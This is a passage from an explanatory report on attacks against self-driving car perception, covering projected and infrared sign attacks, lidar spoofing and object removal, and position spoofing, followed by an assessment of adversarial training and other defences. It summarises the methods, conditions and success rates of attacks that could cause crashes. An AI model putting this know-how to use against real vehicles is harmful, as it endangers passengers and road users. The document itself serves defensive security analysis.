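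The cameras correctly recorded the light that reached them, but the software treated a flat picture as a physical object. Nassi and colleagues proposed a separate check that decides from the camera image alone whether an object is real. Training seems well suited to this task because the image contains clues, such as the advertisement surrounding a stop sign or a projected pedestrian's lack of depth. Requiring an object to stay visible for longer would stop the 125-millisecond version of the attack, but it would fail if the attacker left the projector on.

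Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, so infrared attacks aim to change the camera's image without anyone noticing. In the 2026 paper *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected an infrared pattern onto traffic signs to make recognition models give a specific wrong answer. Earlier infrared attacks could cause errors but couldn't control which ones. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, which included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The equipment cost less than $50.

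The "up to" figure describes the best condition, not the average. The attacker must also be able to query the target classifier and see its scores, and the target must rely on vision alone and have a camera with no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that this is realistic because filters cost money and make cameras worse in low light, so many manufacturers leave them out. They name recent Teslas as an example of reliance on vision.

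They dismiss maps as a defence rather quickly, arguing that maps can be out of date and that a car will probably brake anyway if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map gives 80. This objection is fair for an appearing attack but weaker for a hiding attack on a permanent sign, which the map may already contain.

A filter would block the infrared light before it reached the sensor, so the model wouldn't need to handle it. Where a filter isn't practical, Zimmer and colleagues propose a detector for infrared patterns on signs. Its best F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99%. They designed it specifically for this kind of attack, so it may score lower against an attacker who adapts to it.

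### Laser pulses and lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflections, so an attacker's laser pulse that reaches the sensor at the right moment makes it record a point where there is nothing. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which delayed copies of a lidar's signal produced two "ghost walls" at false distances.

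An attacker can use a laser to add false points to a lidar's data without making the driving software detect an obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested such attacks on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers reproduced the best available spoofing attack indoors and fed the resulting points into Apollo's perception model. They also tried points in different shapes. None of these attempts produced an obstacle, because a real vehicle about seven metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the laser could fake.

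Attackers could do better by working out which few points would mislead the model. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers an attacker who creates a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead by firing a laser from the roadside or from a car in the next lane. In Apollo's simulator, the false vehicle made a fast-moving car brake hard, which could injure the people inside. This is a system-level result, but the road and the car were simulated.

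The opposite attack hides a real object by flooding the lidar with pulses that obscure the true reflections. This is arguably worse, since the car may hit something it would otherwise have avoided. Newer lidars are designed to resist such attacks by giving their own pulses a recognisable signature. Takami Sato of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues examined nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both first-generation and later models, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

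Many earlier experiments took place in controlled conditions. On a road, the attacker has to keep a laser aimed at a small sensor on a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that automatically finds and tracks the lidar and aims the laser at it. They used it to spoof the lidar on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. They also designed a removal attack that can work against lidars with pulse signatures if the attacker knows something about the scan's timing.

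The researchers tested the removal attack on a complete driving system, using an experimental vehicle with a Velodyne lidar and the open-source software Autoware.ai. They ran the tests at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. A vehicle at that speed can stop within a fraction of a metre, so the tests can't show how a car would cope in traffic. The 60 km/h result removes one of the better reasons to doubt these attacks, the difficulty of aiming at a moving car. It doesn't show what a modern self-driving taxi with several kinds of sensor would do.

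*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how hiding an object from a car's lidar can lead to a crash. The lidar must miss the object, the car must rely on the lidar enough to disregard its other sensors, and the attacker must keep the signal going almost continuously at close range. The planner chooses a path into the object only if all three conditions are met. The second is probably the hardest to meet on a car that also has cameras and radar, though how well such cross-checks work depends on how the car weighs a missing lidar detection against a clear camera image.

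Training the lidar model helps more against attacks that add points than against attacks that remove them. A model can learn that added points look too sparse for a real vehicle. If an attack erases an object's reflections, the model has no data from which to recognise it. At best, it might learn that the gap is suspicious and that the car should slow down.

### False positions

A car can also recognise everything around it correctly and still be wrong about where it is. A false satellite-positioning signal is the most obvious way to cause this. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* lists it as a known attack that makes a car leave its planned route. How far a real car would stray depends on how much it relies on the satellite signal. A car that steers by lane markings may take a wrong turning but stay in its lane, while one that steers by stored coordinates could drift out of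 its lane.

Many self-driving cars also find their position by matching lidar scans to a stored map. This helps protect them against false satellite signals, but attackers can target the matching instead. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes its attack as the first practical lidar spoofing attack on this kind of positioning. The attacker adds false points so that the scan fits the map best in the wrong place. *SoK* traces the possible results, which include the car drifting to one side and, when the attack disrupts its estimate of its own movement, leaving the road.

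Such an attack also needs less persistence than removing an object. *SoK* rates the required continuity as medium rather than high, perhaps because an error in position can carry over from one scan to the next. But the attack again works only if the car gives lidar priority over its other sources of position. A better sign-recognition model would not help, because the car could read every sign correctly and still steer by the wrong position on the map.

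## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it buy?

On the most widely used benchmark, adversarial training has raised the share of attacked images that the best model classifies correctly from almost zero to about 74%. The training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and most of the protection can disappear when an attacker alters images in a way the training didn't cover.

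### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it makes as few mistakes as possible on a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training replaces each example with the most harmful altered version that the training program can find. Madry and colleagues set out the usual form of the method in 2017, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still call it the de facto standard. The aim is to find the weights that solve:

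min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The network f has weights θ, and the loss L is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss from the most harmful allowed change to one image. E is the average of this loss over all images, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as low as possible.

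S is a threat model in mathematical form. In the most common version, an attacker may raise or lower each colour value in an image by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. A person would usually notice little or no change.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a good approximation. It adds a small random change to the image. It then calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and shifts every value slightly in that direction. If a value moves past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. After several rounds, it adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely for the altered image. Then it repeats the search on another image, because the weights have changed and the old attack may no longer work.

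The altered image keeps its original label. This is reasonable for a stop sign whose colours have changed by 3%, because it is still a stop sign. It also means the method only works when the trainer knows the right answer for the altered input.

The search greatly increases the compute needed for training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-round search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. The factor is nine rather than eleven (ten rounds plus the weight update) probably because each round needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights.

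Faster versions of adversarial training use a single round. Pan and Yao trained the same small network with more than twenty methods and timed them. Multi-round training took about 7,000 seconds, while most single-round methods took between 1,800 and 3,000. One single-round method, LIET, reached 50.0% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the best multi-round version.

Single-round training can also fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the harmful changes that a one-round search finds but not those that a longer search would find, so its robustness falls to almost nothing while its accuracy on unaltered images stays high. In Pan and Yao's tests, the robustness of a method called ELLE averaged 32% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. A developer who checked only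 unaltered images, or attacked the network with the same one-round search, could miss the collapse.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

A model with two features illustrates the problem. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else". With weights (3, −2), a stop sign with features (0.2, 0.1) scores 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the model classifies it correctly.

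If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, lowering the first by 0.1 takes 0.3 off the score, and raising the second by 0.1 takes off another 0.2. The score drops by 0.5 to −0.1, so the answer flips.

In a linear model like this, the worst drop is the limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.1 × (3 + 2). Halving both weights wouldn't help, because the score would halve too. Faint changes can do so much damage to an image because their effects add up. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker can push all of them slightly in the harmful direction at once.

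The model becomes more robust to attack if it ignores the second feature. With weights (3, 0), the score is 0.6 and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.3, so it stays positive and the answer doesn't change. But the model can no longer use the information in the second feature. Suppose an object that isn't a stop sign has features (0.1, 0.2). The original weights correctly give it a score of −0.1, but the new weights give it 0.3, so the model calls it a stop sign even though nobody has tampered with it.

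Researchers therefore report ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tested within a stated limit. On these two inputs, the original weights have an ordinary accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%, because an attacker can flip both answers. The safer weights score 50% on both measures.

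No model could do better than 50% under attack here, because the attacker can turn either input into (0.15, 0.15), and whatever the model answers there will be wrong for one of them. If the two objects differed by more than 0.2 in some feature, twice the attacker's limit, one model could get both right with or without an attack. How much accuracy a model must lose to become robust therefore depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the changes an attacker can make. Real networks aren't linear, but they also use many faint patterns that are informative on average and easy for an attacker to reverse.

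### The best results so far

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models on these images using AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, under the 8/255 limit. A network with ordinary training classifies almost none of the attacked images correctly.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. Their model was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. The MeanSparse entry, which modifies the same model after training, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the higher figure and so lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, which now looks wrong.

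The correction is typical. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defences and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench excludes some types of defence, such as those that behave randomly, because they often make attacks harder to find without making the model much more robust.

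Progress has been slow lately. An old copy of the leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* lists a 2021 model first, at 66.56%. The record then rose about seven points in three years and hasn't moved in the almost two years since. With ten classes and tiny pictures, the benchmark should be among the easiest places to make progress, though some researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Scores are much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

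Robust accuracy also falls as the limit on pixel changes rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network with ten-round adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing would give 10%. A change of 32/255 is only about an eighth of the brightness range, while a black sticker on a white background changes the pixels it covers by nearly the full range. But the sticker leaves the rest of the sign unchanged, so it is a different kind of attack.

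### What more computing power could achieve

To test whether the problem was simply a lack of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on artificial images that varied in quantity and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. In these formulas, robust accuracy rises with scale but levels off near 90%.

To find out why, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, the team calculated an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, very close to the fitted ceiling.

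The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. In about 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an image that people still read correctly, so counting the invalid images as failures understates the network's robustness. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

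The close match between the ceiling and the human score is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. The human score comes from only three people, all on the research team. They were also tested on images designed to fool the network, and might do worse on images designed to fool people. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any existing model. Still, the invalid images show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, for the same reason that 50% was the best possible score in the two-feature example.

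Even reaching human performance looks impractical with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which would occupy 25,000 high-end chips for around 3,000 years. Training their record model took a little over 10^21, roughly a billionth as much. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, more computing power won't be enough without better training methods.

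### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give their ordinary accuracy without saying how well a normal model does on the same images. Bunzel filled in the comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, in four groups that differ in the images or in the allowed changes. The ten most robust models in each group lost between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy against the median standard model:

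| Images and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy of the ten most robust models | Gap to the median standard model | Gap to the best standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per colour value | 93.65% | 5.05 points | 5.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall size of the change | 93.80% | 4.90 points | 5.70 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per colour value | 74.87% | 15.13 points | 21.21 points |
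| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes), up to 4/255 per colour value | 77.94% | 4.56 points | 13.06 points |

The robust models get 6.35% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, nearly five times the median standard model's 1.3%.

Adversarial training accounts for only part of this gap, because the robust and standard models often have different designs. Bunzel also compared each robust model with a standard one of the same design or, in roughly half the comparisons, a similar one. The average gap across all the models, not just the top ten, was between 3.5 and 17.5 points. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points, so the loss from adversarial training is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

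On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than a standard model if attackers have altered more than about 6% of the images. This rough estimate assumes that the standard model gets 98.7% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The robust model then makes about five more mistakes per 100 unaltered images, but gets about 74 more right per 100 attacked images.

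The share of road signs that someone has altered to fool a computer must be far below 6%. The 6% figure comes from pictures of horses and ships, so it isn't an estimate for cars, but if all mistakes count equally, adversarial training could easily do more harm than good on the road. However, a mistake that an attacker has planned is likely to be more dangerous than an ordinary one, which the next camera frame may correct. A car company would have to weigh a small, certain loss of accuracy against a rare event that could kill someone.

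Adversarial training also has benefits when nobody is attacking. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and measured how often each stayed correct under random and worst-case changes. In most cases, adversarial training improved both figures more than methods designed for random changes. The drawbacks were lower accuracy on unaltered images and a larger gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

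### Changes outside the stated set

The main limit of adversarial training is that it is designed to produce good performance against every change in the set S, with no guarantee for changes outside it. It therefore can't help with illegitimate cues such as planted cones, which involve no altered image.

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes outside the set it trained on, including bad weather that a car would have to drive in. In an example on the old RobustBench page, an ordinary network got 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images right in heavy simulated fog, while three networks with adversarial training got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, because such training helps on average across different kinds of image damage, according to the same page. One explanation is that training against faint, fine-grained changes makes a network depend more on broad contrasts,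 which fog washes out.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested this limit more thoroughly in *MultiRobustBench*. They attacked 16 defended CIFAR-10 models with nine types of change at 20 strengths each, making 180 attacks. Some attacks changed colour values under various limits, while others shifted hues, moved pixels slightly or bent the image. None of the models had trained on all nine types.

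Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network they had trained against that specific attack, then multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model did as well as the small network. The best average over all 180 attacks was a respectable 67.76, but every model scored 3.30 or lower on its worst attack. Since the small network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, every model was right at most 3.3% of the time under that attack.

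In the worst case, all 16 models did worse than random guessing. A program that labeled every picture "frog" would have been more accurate, since it would be right 10% of the time and no attack could change its answer.

The specialists' results mostly rule out the possibility that some of the 180 attacks are too strong for any model to resist. A score of 3.30 means that the specialist was right about 30 times as often under the same attack, so the task was possible for a model trained on that attack. The hardest attacks to resist were those that moved pixels around. No model scored above 38.48 on average against bending the image, although a person can usually recognise an object through slightly wavy glass.

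A high average across the 180 attacks does little to protect a car if one of them works almost every time and an attacker can find out which. The study is from 2023, and newer models may do better. Talluri's review still ranks worst-case robustness against many attacks as the biggest open problem in the field, but it covers only nine sources and relies on Dai and colleagues for this point.

### Can broader training close the gap?

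Researchers who work on adversarial training can reply that none of these limits is fixed. Larger models, better data and a wider set of attacks still bring gains, and there is good evidence for this when the attack is of a known type. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about three points with a larger model and more artificial images. They also beat it by about one point with the same computing power for training and a model less than a third of the size, because previous researchers had used too large a network and too little data.

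Changing the network itself can also help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy. Gains on small networks don't always carry over to large ones, so the add-on may not improve on the best published results.

Leading models now train on hundreds of millions of artificial images, which Pan and Yao warn can blur the line between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is. Their benchmark bans such images, and the best robust accuracy on it is only around 50%. But their network is much smaller, so most of the difference from 73.71% could have causes other than the ban.

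The evidence is mixed on whether training against more types of attack helps against unknown types. The model with the best average in Dai and colleagues' test was trained on three types of attack and used extra data. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54, while a model trained on only one type, but with a million artificial images, scored 65.44. Better data may therefore have helped the average at least as much as a wider set of attacks.

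Neither extra data nor larger networks solved the problem of low worst-case scores. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues added a million artificial images to a small network's training data. Its average score rose, but its worst-case score stayed about the same. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they adapted too closely to the attacks they had trained on. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the networks got worse at handling bent images.

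The next step is to add each newly discovered attack to the training set. Talluri describes later work in which Dai and colleagues train a model on new attacks one after another while trying to preserve its resistance to the old ones. A car company could do the same with each software update, but it would first have to notice that an attack had happened.

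## How well does adversarial training protect the reading of signs and road scenes?

Adversarial training protects sign and vehicle recognition well against attacks that resemble those in the training set. It helps much less against other kinds of attack. In one 2025 experiment, nearly all of the protection vanished when the researchers made new patches to fool the trained model. None of the experiments below put an adversarially trained model in control of a car, even in simulation.

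Three questions help readers judge such results. Did the researchers test the defence on attacks unlike those in training? Did the attacker know the defence? Did the researchers measure what the model detected, or how the car drove?

### From faint changes to patches

The benchmark results on small photographs mostly concern an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. A sticker instead changes one small region completely.

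A sticker can lower a linear model's score far more than a faint change to every pixel can, if the model's weight is concentrated under the sticker. Suppose the model's features are the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. An attacker who can shift every pixel by up to 8/255 can lower the score by at most 0.031, wherever the weights lie. A sticker that covers 5% of a mid-grey image and can turn each covered pixel black or white changes those pixels by 0.5. If every pixel has the same weight, the sticker lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If all the weight lies under the sticker, the score drops by 0.5, about 16 times as much as with the faint change.

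Training against faint changes therefore doesn't penalise this model for relying on one small region, but training against stickers does. To resist a sticker, a model has to recognise a stop sign from several parts, such as its outline, colour and letters, so that losing one doesn't change the answer.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested whether training against faint changes also helps against stickers. They added simulated stickers to images of 40 stop signs. Most of the trained models did little better than an undefended one, and even the best got fewer than half of the signs right under strong attacks. In a similar test on face recognition, the attacker could repaint only a pair of glasses covering 6.5% of the image. The most robust model got less than 40% of the faces right, and its accuracy on unaltered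 faces was about 20 percentage points lower than the original model's.

The stop-sign figures are rough because there were only 40 signs, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. But the same models resisted faint changes much better, which suggests that the training worked but prepared them for a different kind of attack.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik then kept the min-max training loop but let the attacker change only a rectangle of fixed size, placed anywhere in the image and filled with any colours. At each step, the training program has to find a harmful position as well as harmful colours. Searching every position would be slow, so they developed two faster approximations.

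They report that models trained on these rectangles were highly robust against stickers on stop signs, painted glasses and a patch that works on any object. Stickers and glasses aren't rectangles, so the protection extended to new shapes. However, all three attacks cover a small part of the image with something visible, and the model only had to label the image, not find a sign in a street scene. The trainer also has to choose the rectangle's size in advance, and an attacker can use a sticker larger than that.

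### Old patches and new patches

Reading street scenes requires an object detector, and making patches to fool one takes a long time. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, spent 49.4 hours making one patch with an existing method. Their own method, incremental patch generation, repeatedly updates a patch using small random samples of images. It produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 4.5 hours each, on a single consumer graphics card. The new patches' average attack success rate was slightly lower, at 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the existing method.

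Lee and colleagues then trained a YOLO detector on everyday photographs, half of them with patches from a set of 50. The patches were designed to hide objects from the detector, and the attack success rate was the share of objects it missed. Training cut that rate from 62.1% to 16.2% for the patches used in training. But when they ran the attack again to make new patches against the trained detector, the rate was 58.8%, only 3.3 points lower than before training.

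The 16.2% may also be too low. The trained detector scored 0.755 on images with familiar patches but only 0.468 on clean images, using a standard detection score from 0 to 1. Covering part of a picture shouldn't make objects easier to detect, so the two sets of test images probably differed in some other way. The patched images may have overlapped with the training images.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the training significantly improves the detector's inherent robustness. Their figures support this for patches of random noise, where the share of missed objects fell from 52.5% to 17.8%, but barely for new adversarial patches. The training did little harm on clean images. The detector found 60.8% of objects, up from 59.6%, and 70.9% of its detections were correct, down from 74.4%.

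One likely reason that training on patches worked so much better for Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik than for Lee and colleagues is that their training loop kept making new rectangles against the current version of the model. Lee and colleagues used a fixed set of patches, so the detector could learn to ignore those patches and still have the weakness that made them work. They considered it impractical to make a new patch at every step for detectors because there are so many possible positions and sizes.

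Unlike the old patches, the new ones were unfamiliar to the trained detector and were made with full access to it. The study did not test unfamiliar patches made against the original detector, which would have separated these two effects. A real attacker might not have a car company's model and would then have to rely on a transfer attack, which could have a success rate below 58.8%.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained patch-detection software on one patch, then tested it on that patch and nine others, using general photographs. The best detectors for familiar patches used image features from VGG16, an older type of network, and were right 98% to 100% of the time. Features from a vision transformer, a newer type, worked better on unfamiliar patches. A company that tests defences only on known patches could therefore choose the wrong one.

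### A driver-assistance system under attack

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that drives real cars. It comes from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, and one of its tasks is to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the image of that vehicle in recorded video and measured how much the estimate changed.

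When the vehicle was within 20 metres, the strongest attack, Auto-PGD, made it seem 34.45 metres farther away on average. A system that relied on this false distance might not brake in time. The other attacks were random noise, FGSM, which makes a single gradient step, and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch from frame to frame.

Researchers retrained the model on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. Against Auto-PGD at close range, the average error fell to 16.83 metres after training on FGSM, 7.78 metres after CAP-Attack and 7.43 metres after random noise. A model trained on a mixture of all four attacks had an error of 5.84 metres, but that mixture included Auto-PGD.

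These are large gains against an unfamiliar attack, but their cause is in doubt. Training on random noise removed almost four-fifths of the error, even though such noise contains no information about how an attacker would mislead the model. Chen and colleagues describe fixed sets of attacked images but no new attacks on the retrained models. Perhaps almost any retraining changes the model enough to spoil an attack designed for the old version. If so, an attacker who designed a new attack for the retrained model might recover much of the lost effect, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

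Training on the wrong attack also made detection worse. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with RP2 stickers, the attack from Eykholt's group, and tested it on FGSM. Its detection score was 40.78%, compared with 72.65% for an undefended detector.

Training on other attacks didn't clearly help against the stickers either. The undefended detector scored 88.97% on stickered signs, while the four detectors trained on other attacks or on the mixture scored between 81.95% and 87.83%. The trained detectors found slightly more signs but also made more false detections. The stickers were a weak attack in this test, so there was little room for improvement.

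A defence also has to work when nobody is attacking. Chen and colleagues give no results for adversarially trained models on clean images, but random noise is a reasonable substitute, since it changed the undefended model's average distance estimate by at most 0.30 metres. The table compares how much each defence helps under attack with how much it harms accuracy under noise. A negative error means the vehicle ahead seems closer than it should.

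| Defence | Added time per image | Average error within 20 metres, Auto-PGD | Average error at 60 to 80 metres, random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 34.45 m | 0.14 m |
| Adversarial training on all four attacks | None | 5.84 m | −43.04 m |
| Blurring the image | About 20 ms | 25.57 m | −1.89 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | About 20 ms | 5.04 m | −24.18 m |
| Fewer brightness levels | About 20 ms | 28.87 m | −2.57 m |
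| Repairing the image with a generative model | 1 to 2 seconds | 4.98 m | −5.27 m |

Repairing the image gives the smallest error under attack, but it is far too slow. It takes one to two seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres in that time. Adversarial training takes no extra time on the road, but an error of −43.04 metres could make a car brake hard for a vehicle that is still far away.

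Chen and colleagues explain this error as a trade-off for robustness at close range, but that doesn't fit their other results very well. At the same distance, the same model had an average error of less than 1.5 metres under each of the other three attacks, and the model trained only on Auto-PGD had an error of 0.05 metres under noise. The −43.04 could come from an unstable training run or a mistake in the table, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general drawback of adversarial training.

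### Printed patches and a simulated drive

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used stop signs to compare adversarial training with a defence that uses no attacks in training. The defence, also called AdROD, randomly varies the detector's weights and shuffles pixels within small blocks of the image. It runs up to ten of these altered detectors on a frame, so a patch that fools one may fail against another. One version runs all ten continuously, while the other switches them on only when a sign the car has been tracking suddenly disappears.

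The comparison included a detector trained on patched stop signs. Three attacks hid stop signs from an undefended detector 70% to 85% of the time, but from this one only 15% to 19% of the time. The training also lowered a standard detection score for clean images from 0.562 to 0.539.

The same detector gave much less protection to other objects. For patches on cars, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to between 50% and 61%, depending on the patch. For patches on people, it barely changed in one test (68.5% to 67.6%) and rose in the other (58.7% to 64.6%). A faint see-through pattern over the whole stop sign also got past this detector more often than it got past AdROD, even though the detector had been trained on stop signs. Training would therefore have to cover many combinations of object and attack.

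Wu, Guo and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector from 20 to 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in every frame from 8 to 4 metres and in 46% from 4 metres to 1 metre. A car that stores the signs it detects, as several production cars do, would probably have recorded this one before the patch began to work.

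The two versions of AdROD cut the average attack success rate to 2.5% and 5.8%. The detector trained on stop signs did about as well, but one trained on patched people did much worse. In another test, with a different camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, the attack still succeeded against AdROD 22% to 35% of the time. The figures from the private road may therefore be optimistic for other cars.

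The attacker in these comparisons designed the patches against the undefended detector, so the good results for stop-sign training don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker. AdROD was tested against attackers who knew everything about it except its random numbers. Their highest success rate on stop signs was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% without that knowledge.

This is encouraging, but the attack got weaker when the patch was optimised against ten altered detectors instead of two, even though ten should approximate the real defence better. The optimiser may have failed to find the most harmful patch. For much the same reason, RobustBench excludes defences that behave randomly, so AdROD needs independent testing.

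Wu, Guo and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next. A simulated car approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and began to brake once it detected the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed more than one stop in ten even after the researchers weakened the patch by matching its brightness to the surroundings.

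With AdROD running continuously, the car missed no stops at any speed. With the version that switches on when a sign disappears, it rarely missed a stop, and only at 40 km/h. Wu, Guo and colleagues report this test for the undefended detector and AdROD but not for the adversarially trained detectors, so the test doesn't show whether adversarial training would have stopped the car in time. AdROD covers only hiding attacks, not false signs.

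### A camouflaged car

Attackers can also cover a whole vehicle with a camouflage pattern. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) targeted models that combine images from six cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. They designed the camouflage in a simulator, printed it and stuck it to a full-size Audi. The camouflage hid the car from the model it was designed for in about half of the images in which that model had detected the car with normal paint.

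To test a defence, researchers made 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car and used them to further train eight models. The camera settings differed from those in the test, but the camouflage was the same. For BEVFormer-base, the model the attack was designed for, the detection score had fallen from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with camouflage. The further training raised it to 0.615.

Smaller versions of the model recovered less. One version's score rose from 0.285 under attack to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for a car with normal paint. The smallest version's score rose from 0.381 to 0.416. A different model, which marks the area each vehicle covers, improved from 0.253 to 0.614, well above its score of 0.509 with normal paint.

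That last result suggests that some of the gain did not come from learning to resist attacks. The models were built for real camera images and had done poorly in the simulator until Lyu and colleagues briefly trained them on simulated scenes. Another 500 simulated samples might have improved their scores even if the car in them had normal paint. Training a second set of models on 500 samples of the ordinary car would have measured this effect, but Lyu and colleagues report no such comparison.

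The paper also reports no test with a new camouflage. The models may have learned that this particular pattern means "car". That would help if many people copied the pattern, but not if an attacker designed another. Generating a new pattern takes about 20 hours on one graphics card, according to the paper, although printing it and covering a car would take longer.

### Does training on damaged signs help?

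Traffic signs also fade, rust and peel, and car companies need to train for this anyway. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that simulates such damage. A generative model learns from pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, then produces realistic wear. The attack adjusts the wear until a classifier misreads the sign.

*SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) describes tests of simulated damage to traffic signs. The researchers used two sets of signs and eight types of classifier, and the simulated damage almost always fooled the smaller networks. It also worked with printed speed-limit signs photographed from different distances and angles. In a study, 32 people rated the simulated damage as nearly as natural as real damage.

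Training on these images made classifiers better at reading signs with real damage. This is useful because a worn sign can mislead every car that passes until someone replaces it. The training might also help against an attacker who disguises an attack as ordinary wear.

However, the reported gain is for natural damage, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over to malicious patches. Rust and fading follow patterns that a model can learn, while an attacker can choose a pattern that no weather would produce. Lee and colleagues' results support this doubt. Their trained detector became much better at coping with patches of random noise, which are a kind of meaningless damage, but barely better with new adversarial patches.

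Ordinary disturbances may also make an attack stronger. Kumar and Agarwal found that adversarial patches alone cut one network's accuracy on general photographs from 76% to 30%. With simulated camera noise added, accuracy fell below 4%. Their table has no figures for noise without a patch, so some of the extra loss may come from the noise itself. Still, a model that can handle a patch on a clean image may fail when the image is also noisy, so it would be sensible to train on patches and noise together.

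### How far the evidence goes

The studies differ most in how they treat the attacker:

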